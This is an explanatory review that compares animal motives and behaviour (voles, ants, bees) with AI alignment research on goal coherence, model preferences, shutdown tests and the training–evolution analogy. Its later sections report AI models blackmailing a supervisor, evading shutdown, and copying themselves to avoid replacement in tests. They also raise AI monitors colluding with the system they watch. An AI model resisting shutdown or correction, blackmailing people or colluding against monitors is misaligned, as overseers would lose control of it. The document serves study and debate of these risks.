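The best-known mammal experiment involves voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. Male prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in reward. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into this area in adult male meadow voles, which roughly tripled the amount of receptor there.

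Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then had three hours in which he could huddle with her or with a stranger. All 11 males with the extra receptors spent more time with their partner than with the stranger, as did 12 of the 20 males in the control groups. If each male were equally likely to prefer either female, the chance of all 11 choosing their partner would be 1 in 2,048. A drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor removed the preference.

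Lim and colleagues suggest that the added receptors linked the pleasure of mating to the smell of one particular female. The gene couldn't specify which female, so the male's attachment to her was a learned goal that grew from a change in his innate wiring. Byrnes describes human friendships similarly, though no one has shown that they use the same circuit.

The experiment doesn't isolate a change in motive, because in rats a similar change makes memories of other rats last longer. The voles may have become better at recognising their partners as well as fonder of them. The change also affected only some of the traits that distinguish prairie voles. The treated males approached pups sooner, but they didn't groom or retrieve them more than other males.

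The receptor doesn't always make animals friendlier, either. *Introduction of the human AVPR1A gene substantially alters brain receptor expression patterns* mentions that blocking it in rats can increase social contact, probably because the rats are less anxious. Single genes can also look more important than they are. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that prairie voles born without working receptors for the hormone oxytocin still form pairs, though researchers thought for years that they needed oxytocin to do so. One gene can redirect a motive when the rest of the circuit is already there, as it was in meadow voles.

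Florida carpenter ant workers behave differently from one another even though their genes are much alike. Small workers, called minors, do most of the foraging, while large ones, called majors, mostly defend the nest. In 2016 Daniel Simola and colleagues tested whether this difference depends on how tightly cells pack their DNA, since tightly packed genes are harder to use. They injected the brains of newly emerged majors with a drug that keeps the packing loose. The majors began to forage like minors, and some were still foraging up to 50 days later. In 2020 Karl Glastad and colleagues found that the treatment works in the first five days of adult life but not at ten days.

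A major worker ant already has the legs, senses and brain it needs to fetch food, and one dose of the drug at the right age seems to make it do so. But the drug affects many genes, and nobody checked whether it also changed how well the ants learned.

### Breeding cleverer animals

A few researchers have come closer to the ideal experiment by trying to raise an animal's capacity. Starting in the 1920s, Robert Tryon bred rats according to how well they got through a maze, and after several generations he had a "bright" line and a "dull" line. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave both lines a wider set of tests. The bright rats were more motivated by food, the reward in the maze, and the dull rats were more afraid of the apparatus. The dull rats did just as well on some other tasks, including escaping from water. Tryon had probably bred for appetite and calm as much as for intelligence.

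Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies directly for brain size. In 2013 they reported that within two generations, one line had brains about 9% larger than the other, relative to body size. Females from the large-brained line did better at a task that involved telling two quantities apart. The following year the team reported that the large-brained fish also explored more and released less of a stress hormone when confined. Greater capacity alone might explain this difference in temperament, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young, and the calmer temperament may have come with one of those changes instead.

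Changing a single gene doesn't avoid the problem. In 1999 Joe Tsien's laboratory gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps connections between neurons grow stronger. The mice remembered objects, places and shocks for longer. Two years later Min Zhuo and colleagues found that they also reacted more strongly to lasting pain, because the pain system uses the same receptor. Their stronger reaction therefore isn't evidence that being cleverer made them more averse to injury.

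Brain size and motive can even change together in one animal. In the Indian jumping ant, workers fight for the right to breed after the queen dies. Clint Penick and colleagues (2021) found that the winners' brains were 19% smaller than those of foragers, and that the winners stopped hunting and lived as egg-layers. When the researchers forced some of them back into ordinary work, their brains grew again within six to eight weeks. The ants' ovaries, venom and smell also changed, so hormones could be driving all of these changes.

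None of these animals developed a motive that clearly came from greater capacity, but none of the experiments could have isolated one. The increases, such as a 9% larger brain in guppies, were also too small to show what would happen to an agent that became vastly more capable. Comparing guppies with people would cover a much larger range, but people also differ from guppies in having hands, language and a long childhood.

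### Why a worker bee raises her sisters

A honeybee queen can look like a simple animal directing thousands of cleverer ones. She does little except lay eggs, while the workers navigate over several kilometres, remember which flowers are worth visiting and dance to tell one another where those flowers are. Yet workers hardly ever breed, and they spend their lives looking after the queen's offspring.

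In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection could favour this. Suppose a worker could raise either *c* offspring of her own or *b* extra siblings. Genes for helping spread if

*r*(sibling) × *b* > *r*(offspring) × *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, which measures how much of an animal's genetic material a relative is likely to pass on. A worker's relatedness to her own offspring is ½. Male bees hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. Full sisters are therefore related by ¾, but a sister and brother by only ¼. If a colony raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is ½, the same as for the worker's own offspring. Selection then favours helping if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring, for instance 11 instead of 10.

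That works only if the queen mates with one male. If she mates with ten, most of the workers are half-sisters, their average relatedness to their siblings falls to about 0.28, and a worker would have to raise 18 or 19 siblings to make up for ten offspring. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of the ancestors of 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants, and found that the early queens in all eight lineages they examined had mated with one male. Some biologists, including E. O. Wilson, have denied that relatedness explains why sterile workers evolved, but most specialists still think it does.

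Honeybee queens today mate with ten or more males, yet their workers still seldom breed, partly because workers police one another. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Other workers' genetic stake in a male depends on who laid the egg.

| Who laid the male egg | A worker's relatedness to it |
|---|---|
| The worker herself | ½ |
| Her full sister | ⅜ |
| The queen | ¼ |
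| Her half-sister | ⅛ |

A worker shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons when most of those workers are her half-sisters. Selection therefore favours workers that destroy one another's eggs. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put male eggs laid by queens and by workers into honeybee colonies. Within a day, the bees had removed nearly all of the worker-laid eggs but left many of the queen-laid ones. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks later compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers tried to lay in species where this policing was more effective. When the queen dies and the colony can't replace her, many honeybee workers begin to lay.

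Much of the workers' restraint therefore comes from enforcement, and a bee that destroys her half-sister's egg benefits her own genes. LeCun suggests that equally powerful AIs could keep a powerful AI in line, but AI monitors would have no such stake in protecting people unless their developers gave them one. They might do just as well by cooperating with the AI they were meant to watch.

The Cape honeybee of South Africa shows what can happen when a worker has no relatives to help. Its workers can, without mating, lay eggs that develop into females. In about 1990, after beekeepers had moved Cape bees north, the descendants of a single worker began entering the hives of another subspecies. These invaders lay eggs that the host bees fail to destroy, and they do almost none of the foraging. The host workers die without being replaced, and the colony collapses. The invaders have much the same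 abilities as the workers they live among, but their genes spread more if they breed than if they help.

Kinship explains why selection gave workers their motives, but workers respond to cues such as smell rather than to genes themselves, so other species can exploit them. Some ants steal the young of *Temnothorax* ants, which grow up in their captors' nest and care for the captors' brood. In 2009 Alexandra Achenbach and Susanne Foitzik reported that these captive workers killed about two thirds of their captors' female pupae. The captives have no offspring to protect, but the killing reduces raids on relatives in nearby nests, so selection can still favour it.

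An AI isn't related to people, which also weakened Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby. Developers might still give it a motive to care for people directly, just as a *Temnothorax* worker can care for brood unrelated to her. But among bees, natural selection also maintains the motive, because genes that make workers neglect their kin tend to disappear along with the kin. Developers would have to maintain the motive themselves by testing and retraining their systems, and would have to keep the power to do so.

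### A queen's effect on learning

The queen also influences workers through a mixture of pheromones, which attracts attendants to lick and feed her and helps stop workers' ovaries from developing. In 2007 Vanina Vergoz, Haley Schreurs and Alison Mercer tested whether these pheromones affect learning too. They gave bees an odour together with a mild electric shock. A bee that has learned the connection sticks out her sting when she smells the odour again. Young workers that had lived with the queen's pheromone failed to link the odour with the shock, although they could still learn that an odour meant sugar. Older workers learned both.

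One ingredient of the pheromone resembles dopamine, which insects use to learn about unpleasant things. The researchers suggested that the effect keeps young attendants from coming to dislike the queen. The effect wears off by the age when workers start foraging and need to learn from danger.

The bees show that learning can be blocked selectively, but the young bees couldn't learn about any odour that came with a shock, whether or not it had to do with the queen. An overseer might try to block an AI in a similar way from learning anything that would turn it against people, but a capable AI would need to know when its overseers had made mistakes in order to help correct them. The young bee also loses little by staying attached to the queen, because their interests largely match.

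### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that things could go badly even if a far more capable being sincerely wanted to serve a simpler one. He imagines ants with loyal human servants and writes seven short memoirs by the servants. In each memoir the servants have a different rule, and most of the rules resemble approaches that researchers have proposed for AI.

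| What the humans may do | What happens | Similar approach to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies because nobody has studied it | Training for tasks people understand |
| Whatever brings the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants | Maximising a reward |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it | Learning from demonstrations |
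| Inform the ants, but not act | They can't explain infection to an ant | An AI that only answers questions |
| Act on their knowledge in ways ants can recognise | They lead sick ants away but can't use an antifungal | Allowing only actions people understand |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth | Putting a few human values beyond change |
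| Whatever ants would want if they understood more | A council argues about it, and engineers send ants into space at nearly the speed of light | Inferring people's preferences from behaviour |

Conitzer assumes that a superintelligent AI would be to people roughly as people are to ants, and that people would not enhance their own brains to keep up. He also assumes that any of these kinds of alignment is technically possible, and asks only whether the result would be good. He uses "alignment" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms, rather than caring for them as a kind human might. The anteater farm is a good example of this because the ants couldn't have foreseen it, and no one could explain it to them afterwards. In most stories about AIs that take an instruction too literally, by contrast, a careful person could have seen the trouble coming.

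The comparison poses the most difficulty for people who want an AI that only answers questions, a proposal that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have developed under the name "Scientist AI". They can reasonably reply that people, unlike ants, can ask for a simpler explanation, a prediction to check or a second opinion. Patients take antibiotics without knowing how they work, because they understand what it is to recover. An AI that explained a new drug's likely effects could therefore be far more useful to people than the humans in the memoir are to the ants. This reply is weaker where people couldn't recognise a good result.

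Conitzer considers the related idea that superintelligence might be close enough to human intelligence for people to follow its reasoning with enough help. He doubts it, and points out that a century after the invention of quantum physics, people still have little intuitive grasp of it. But physicists use the theory to build lasers and transistors, and they can tell when it gives a wrong answer. Ants can't use or test human medicine in this way. So quantum physics may show that people can use and test ideas they don't find intuitive, which makes the gap between superintelligence and humans look smaller than the one between humans and ants.

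Russell could object that the council in the last memoir breaks his rule of leaving alone anything whose value is unknown. A council that followed the rule would not put ants in spaceships merely because it thought they would probably like it. It might treat the fungus, since ants visibly try to stay alive, and otherwise leave them in peace. The ants would then miss any benefits they couldn't have asked for. Conitzer allows that people might settle for an outcome like that, but thinks they should admit what they are giving up.

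Many alignment researchers could also say that they have a more modest AI in mind. Conitzer agrees that they often do, and that the work is still worth doing. A system could be dangerous because it is very fast or very good at engineering, even if people could understand each of its ideas. It might also be barely clever enough to build a more powerful successor, and people would then want it to do so carefully.

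The last memoir comes closest to Patel's hope that people could attach an AI's motives to one of its own, richer concepts. The council understands ants much better than they understand themselves, and it sincerely wants to give them what they would want. But an ant that could have views on space travel would be a very different creature, so there may be no right answer for the council to find. People are better placed because they can already say a good deal about what they want for the future, but the same doubt arises for choices they can't yet imagine.

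Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them more reliably than people can, and people might feel safer leaving some choices to it. But he adds that it would also have to be inclined to do what was right, either by nature or because people had made it so.

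## Do more capable AI systems hold firmer goals?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked whether smarter animals and machines are usually less coherent, meaning that their actions less consistently serve one set of goals. He doubted that intelligence makes agents single-minded, because humans are the cleverest animals and constantly undermine their own plans. People who worry about superintelligent AI, by contrast, often imagine it relentlessly pursuing one goal.

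### Ranking animals, people and companies

In the survey described in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), four people each drew up a list, one of AI models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five people sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six different people sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

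Among living things, AI models and institutions alike, the more intelligent one group judged an entry to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. AI models were also judged less coherent than animals of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this difference, since greater intelligence lasts in a lineage only if animals use it in ways that help them reproduce.

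These rankings are the opinions of eleven people, who agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence, partly because the coherence question combined several criteria. These included how well a single fixed goal explains what something does and how far it avoids "self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does very well on the first because it can do only one thing. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the later study, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader suggests that this is why people rate a thermostat as more coherent than Google. Another points out that a baby's few actions all seem to serve being fed and getting to sleep, whereas an adult (who is no worse at getting fed) may take up acrobatics without connecting it to anything else.

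People may therefore judge a creature to be more coherent partly because it looks simple. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. The choice of institutions may also have strengthened the apparent trade-off between intelligence and coherence. An organisation can become well known by being very clever or very single-minded, and organisations that are neither don't come to mind. Among those that do, the cleverer ones can seem less single-minded even if the two qualities are unrelated.

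A more serious objection is that the trend isn't reassuring even if it is real. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent can achieve roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it would achieve 9, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 20% would achieve 200. A LessWrong commenter argues that orcas trying to start a civilisation would be much safer living next to a worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent. Humans might ruin the orcas' efforts through ordinary fishing and shipping, without any consistent policy against them.

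We can also learn little about motives from the survey. An agent that seems incoherent may have many strong, conflicting motives, as people do.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele and colleagues to replace the opinions with measurements. They gave an AI model the same problem many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

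incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent mistakes to those of an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and inconsistent ones to industrial accidents.

Their programming tasks are the simplest example. An attempt to fix a bug scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. If a model passes on a fraction *p* of its attempts, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

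| Passes in 10 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On a single test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that fails once in ten attempts counts as more incoherent than one that always fails. The measure is more informative across many tests. Suppose two models each pass half the time overall. One passes the same half of the tests on every attempt, so its failures are predictable and its incoherence is 0. The other has an even chance of passing each test, so its incoherence is 0.5.

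In the summer of 2025 the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software fixes, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

The clearest result was that models made less consistent errors on problems that led to more actions or to longer reasoning, which is the text a model produces before its final answer. Hard problems might cause both, so the team also compared different attempts at the same problem. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent. However, deliberately giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

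The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

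Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. With o4-mini, averaging a number of attempts divided the variance by roughly that number. In the middle row of the table, averaging five attempts would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and the incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. Averaging is much less useful to an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a company's database.

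When the team repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The team chose this example because it was unusually variable, so it isn't typical, but answers like these are poor evidence of a firm wish to stay switched on.

### The dispute over the "hot mess" study

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and won't serve any stable goal. The LessWrong post argues that the experiments can't support this conclusion.

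One complaint about the measure is that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly makes any errors. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly. An ideal player of rock-paper-scissors might therefore count as highly incoherent.

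The author also accuses the team of emphasising the results that suited them. Larger Gemma 3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions, and only slightly less coherent on the hardest group.

The post's best objection is that the smaller networks missed the lowest point of the mathematical valley because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. Bias can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong goal, and the formula doesn't separate them. Most of the other tasks have the same problem, since a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong probably just doesn't know the chemistry. An AI hiding its aims could also look friendly but inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

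Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective, so nobody should expect to produce one without considerable effort. The post responds with Claude Opus 4.5's argument that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. AI companies are also making that considerable effort, because they want systems that can work on difficult problems for a long time.

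A commenter partly defended the study. In forecasts like Soares's "sharp left turn", an AI's skills carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Such an AI would be good at getting what it wanted, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore slight evidence against these forecasts. The commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

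Hägele and colleagues agreed with some of the criticism. In a reply under the post, they said that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had studied, whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. They have since renamed the measure "error-incoherence" in the paper. In their online summary, they describe the relationship between this measure and model intelligence as inconsistent, and warn that an AI might still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers had trained into it.

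### More consistent preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. Because the order of the options can sway a model, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each option.

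If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and the bicycle to a cake, it should prefer the parrot to the cake. If it prefers the cake, its preferences are circular. Circular preferences became much rarer as models grew, and appeared in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether one set of scores could explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome gets an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for some wavering. The chance that the model picks A over B is then

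P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If A's average score is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick A about 76% of the time. The scores predicted choices more accurately in larger models. They also had some bearing on answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

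Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which someone had reversed the models' preferences, especially their strong ones. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their final goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist being changed. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, with some exceptions, and didn't favor other kinds of power more than smaller models did.

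Later studies support the basic finding but limit what can be concluded from it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores correctly predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was almost as predictable as Qwen3.6-Plus, so size made little difference in these models. The paper focuses mainly on a gap between what models prefer in such tests and how they behave.

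*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found that larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families typically changed their decisions less often when researchers repeated everyday dilemmas with the values behind each option spelled out.

Other tests are less favourable. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements models judged to check whether their preferences changed in the right direction. For example, a model that dislikes a minor injury should dislike a serious one more, and a fatal one most. The models were substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and the paper recommends scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass nearly all such checks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries.

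*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off designed around concerns an AI might have. In each, one option always earned the most points. If a model cares about something, it should become more willing to give up points as the stakes rise. The stakes had a statistically significant effect on the choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

Models rank outcomes consistently when the wording and setting stay much the same, but less consistently when these change. A firm goal would have to stay stable across such changes, because an agent pursuing a goal for long will meet many different situations.

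### Why both findings could be right

A chess player may always prefer winning to losing and still make different mistakes each time she loses. In AI models, Mazeika and colleagues measured something like this preference, and Hägele and colleagues measured something like these mistakes. As a model grows, its preferences could become more orderly while a larger share of its remaining errors on hard problems becomes inconsistent.

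The tasks also differ in length. A model can choose between a parrot and a cake by answering with one letter, whereas fixing software can take dozens of steps, and a small early mistake can change the steps that follow. Neither study shows whether a model would keep working towards a preferred outcome for weeks.

An AI that carries out its plans inconsistently is less likely to achieve a bad goal on any particular attempt. But if it steadily wanted to get hold of something dangerous and could keep trying, it might fail in nineteen different ways and succeed on the twentieth try.

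### Models that avoided being switched off

Other researchers have tested what models do when they learn they are about to be shut down or replaced, and in some tests the models tried to prevent it. In the best-known test, which used a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed the supervisor who planned to switch it off.

Thorstad (2026) reviews the evidence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, focusing on a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that moving on to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models found a way to carry on with the problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

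The models' resistance depended heavily on their instructions, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that a will to survive comes with capability. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%. Grok 4's fell only to 72%, and to 67% when the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was left unfinished. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over every other.

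Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, ran further tests on three leading models. The models' resistance to shutdown disappeared when the researchers explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown: the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. An agent that valued its own survival should have found this message the most alarming. The models may have been confused about which instruction mattered most, and a clear reason seems to have resolved the confusion.

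### A motive, a means or a story

Hinton has described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* quotes him as concluding, "They want to survive like we do." The essay points out that such accounts leave out how the test was set up. Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, show that researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The chatbot then read that the company was shutting it down because the company no longer wanted it to pursue that goal.

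When Quanta asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with the argument from instrumental convergence, which fits the renewable-energy test quite well. Like Russell's coffee robot, the chatbot had a reason to stay on because of its task, and the researchers had told it to put that task above everything else.

Elliott Thornley, whose work Thorstad discusses, has proved a more general version of Russell's point. Suppose someone will press a shutdown button with probability 0.5, and an agent can reduce this to 0.1 by interfering. The agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 9. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 9.5, and interfering has an expected value of 9.9. Even a slight preference for staying on is enough to make the agent interfere, provided that it doesn't mind doing so and meets some standard conditions of rational choice.

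Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, who likes to pick up disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. The dog wants to eat them, but his preference changes when Thorstad asks him to drop them. An AI might likewise want to finish its work unless someone asked it to stop. It might also care more about other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, than about finishing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly told Quanta that someone asked to fetch a coffee doesn't start by gathering all the resources in the world. These replies show that self-preservation isn't inevitable. But developers still have to produce an AI with the right preferences, and Grok 4's results suggest that a plain request isn't always enough.

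Another possibility is that the models are imitating stories. Chatbots learned to write partly from fiction, which contains many machines that refuse to be switched off. The blackmail test also resembled a thriller, with a secret affair and a shutdown planned for five o'clock. Imitation is a less convincing explanation of the maths test, where a model only had to do more maths. Mitchell warns that even a system that was only playing a role could cause a catastrophe if it had access to someone's bank account.

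Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models can't care about survival. In his view, caring requires something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and will fail if the system acts badly. A cell that lets in the wrong chemicals dies, but nothing a chatbot writes affects whether its network keeps working. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but Russell's robot illustrates that an AI can resist being switched off without caring about survival in this sense.

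Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies this shows they would resist when the result would be catastrophic. Schlatter and colleagues tested a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from one model. His caution is reasonable, but it applies to reassuring results too. The newest models he covers are GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4, all from 2025, and a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

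### Firmer goals or new ones

To show that greater capability had created a motive, researchers would need models with the same training that differed only in size. The larger model would have to show a preference that the smaller one lacked, and keep it when the wording, setting and task changed. The researchers would also have to rule out other sources of the preference, such as the training text, the rewards or the instructions.

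None of these studies comes close to that. The models that Mazeika and colleagues compared differed in training as well as size, much as Tryon's bright rats differed from the dull ones in appetite as well as intelligence. Some of the small models may also have chosen inconsistently because they didn't understand the options, which wouldn't mean they had no preferences. The larger models' preferences grew more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the preferences came from what people had written, and greater capability only helped the models absorb them.

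The shutdown tests have a similar problem. Avoiding shutdown takes some skill, so a weaker model that let itself be switched off may have had no reason to keep running, or may not have worked out how.

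## Does AI training resemble evolution, learning in a lifetime, or neither?

If a language model's preferences come from its training, it matters what that training resembles. Some people compare it to evolution, and others to what a person learns in a lifetime. Human desires match what people learn from in their lifetimes more closely than what evolution selected for. Evolution favoured genes that spread, but few people care how far their own genes spread. People who learn from good food, pain and other people's approval usually do care about food, safety and being liked.

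Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. If training is like evolution, the chatbot might care as little about ratings as most people care about spreading their genes. If training is like learning in a lifetime, the chatbot would probably want high ratings, or the things that usually earned them, such as grateful users.

### Three ways to match the parts

| Mapping | Genome | Reward | Learner | Behaviour |
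|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Whatever the finished model treats as good (the training score plays the part of fitness) | The finished model, as it works things out during a task | What the model does in use |
| Training as one lifetime | The network's design and its untrained starting weights | The training score | The network while it trains | What the network has learned to do |
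| Programmers as evolution, training as the lifetime | The code that programmers write, including the rule for giving rewards | The rewards that this code gives out | The network while it trains | What the network has learned to do (the programmers' own aims play the part of fitness) |

Hubinger and Soares compare training to evolution. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, presents both sides of that comparison. The pessimist expects the first superintelligence to have goals that are nothing like its training target. The optimist, Simplicia, replies that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. She is right about behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent that wanted red things would also have passed Hubinger's maze test, as long as every door was red.

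Byrnes's account of the brain fits the analogy between programmers and evolution, because he expects programmers to write an AI's reward function, while animals' reward functions came from evolution.

### Pope's case against the evolution mapping

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training change different things. Natural selection acts on genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can therefore supply learning rules, rewards and some reflexes, but they can't specify everything a person will learn. If a woman spends ten years working out how to read the currents and catch more fish, none of that knowledge gets into her genes.

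AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which changes the learned connections themselves. It calculates how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Developers can repeat this for billions of weights to change the settings that produced a rude answer. Pope says elsewhere that adjusting weights this way controls a system better than a method that uses only results, even if the developers don't know how the network works inside.

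Pope uses the same difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one. In most animals, he says, death wipes out all of that learning. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Brains didn't have to improve suddenly, because they were already learning fast, but what they learned had been lost with each generation.

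Pope doesn't think AI companies waste anything comparable, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of small runs that they then delete. To repeat the human leap the same way, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out what the developer wanted, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the process meant to guide it has, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses armed landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers can learn almost nothing.

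He still thinks AI could improve very fast, either because AIs help with AI research or because they look for new training data themselves. He considers the search for data riskier, since a model that keeps choosing what to learn from could drift away from human values.

In a separate argument about motives, Pope says that a forager's brain and an office worker's brain are more like two training runs of the same program on different data than one system trained in one environment and used in another. People who cite contraception often make the second comparison, but nobody alive today learned anything on the ancestral savannah. The difference between how foragers and office workers behave therefore doesn't show what a finished AI will do when its surroundings change.

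This is a good objection to the usual story, though people also encounter new things in the middle of their lives. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had already formed most of her desires through learning, and she could start taking the pill that week.

### How much one case can prove

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, to write *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Mowshowitz thinks Pope's conditions are too strict. In his view, a learner inside an AI could escape the training process's control if it were better than that process at whatever matters, even if it weren't a billion times more powerful. This could happen without developers creating the learner deliberately or noticing it.

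He also thinks the routes to fast progress that Pope accepts look a lot like culture. An AI that helps train better AIs is doing roughly what people did when they worked out how to teach their children. If such an AI could do a human researcher's job, and a company ran many fast copies of it, progress might speed up by several orders of magnitude.

Mowshowitz argues that the human case is some evidence about AI. He imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years of slow, steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone who learned that this had happened would feel at least a little better about AI, he reasons, so what really happened should make them feel at least a little worse.

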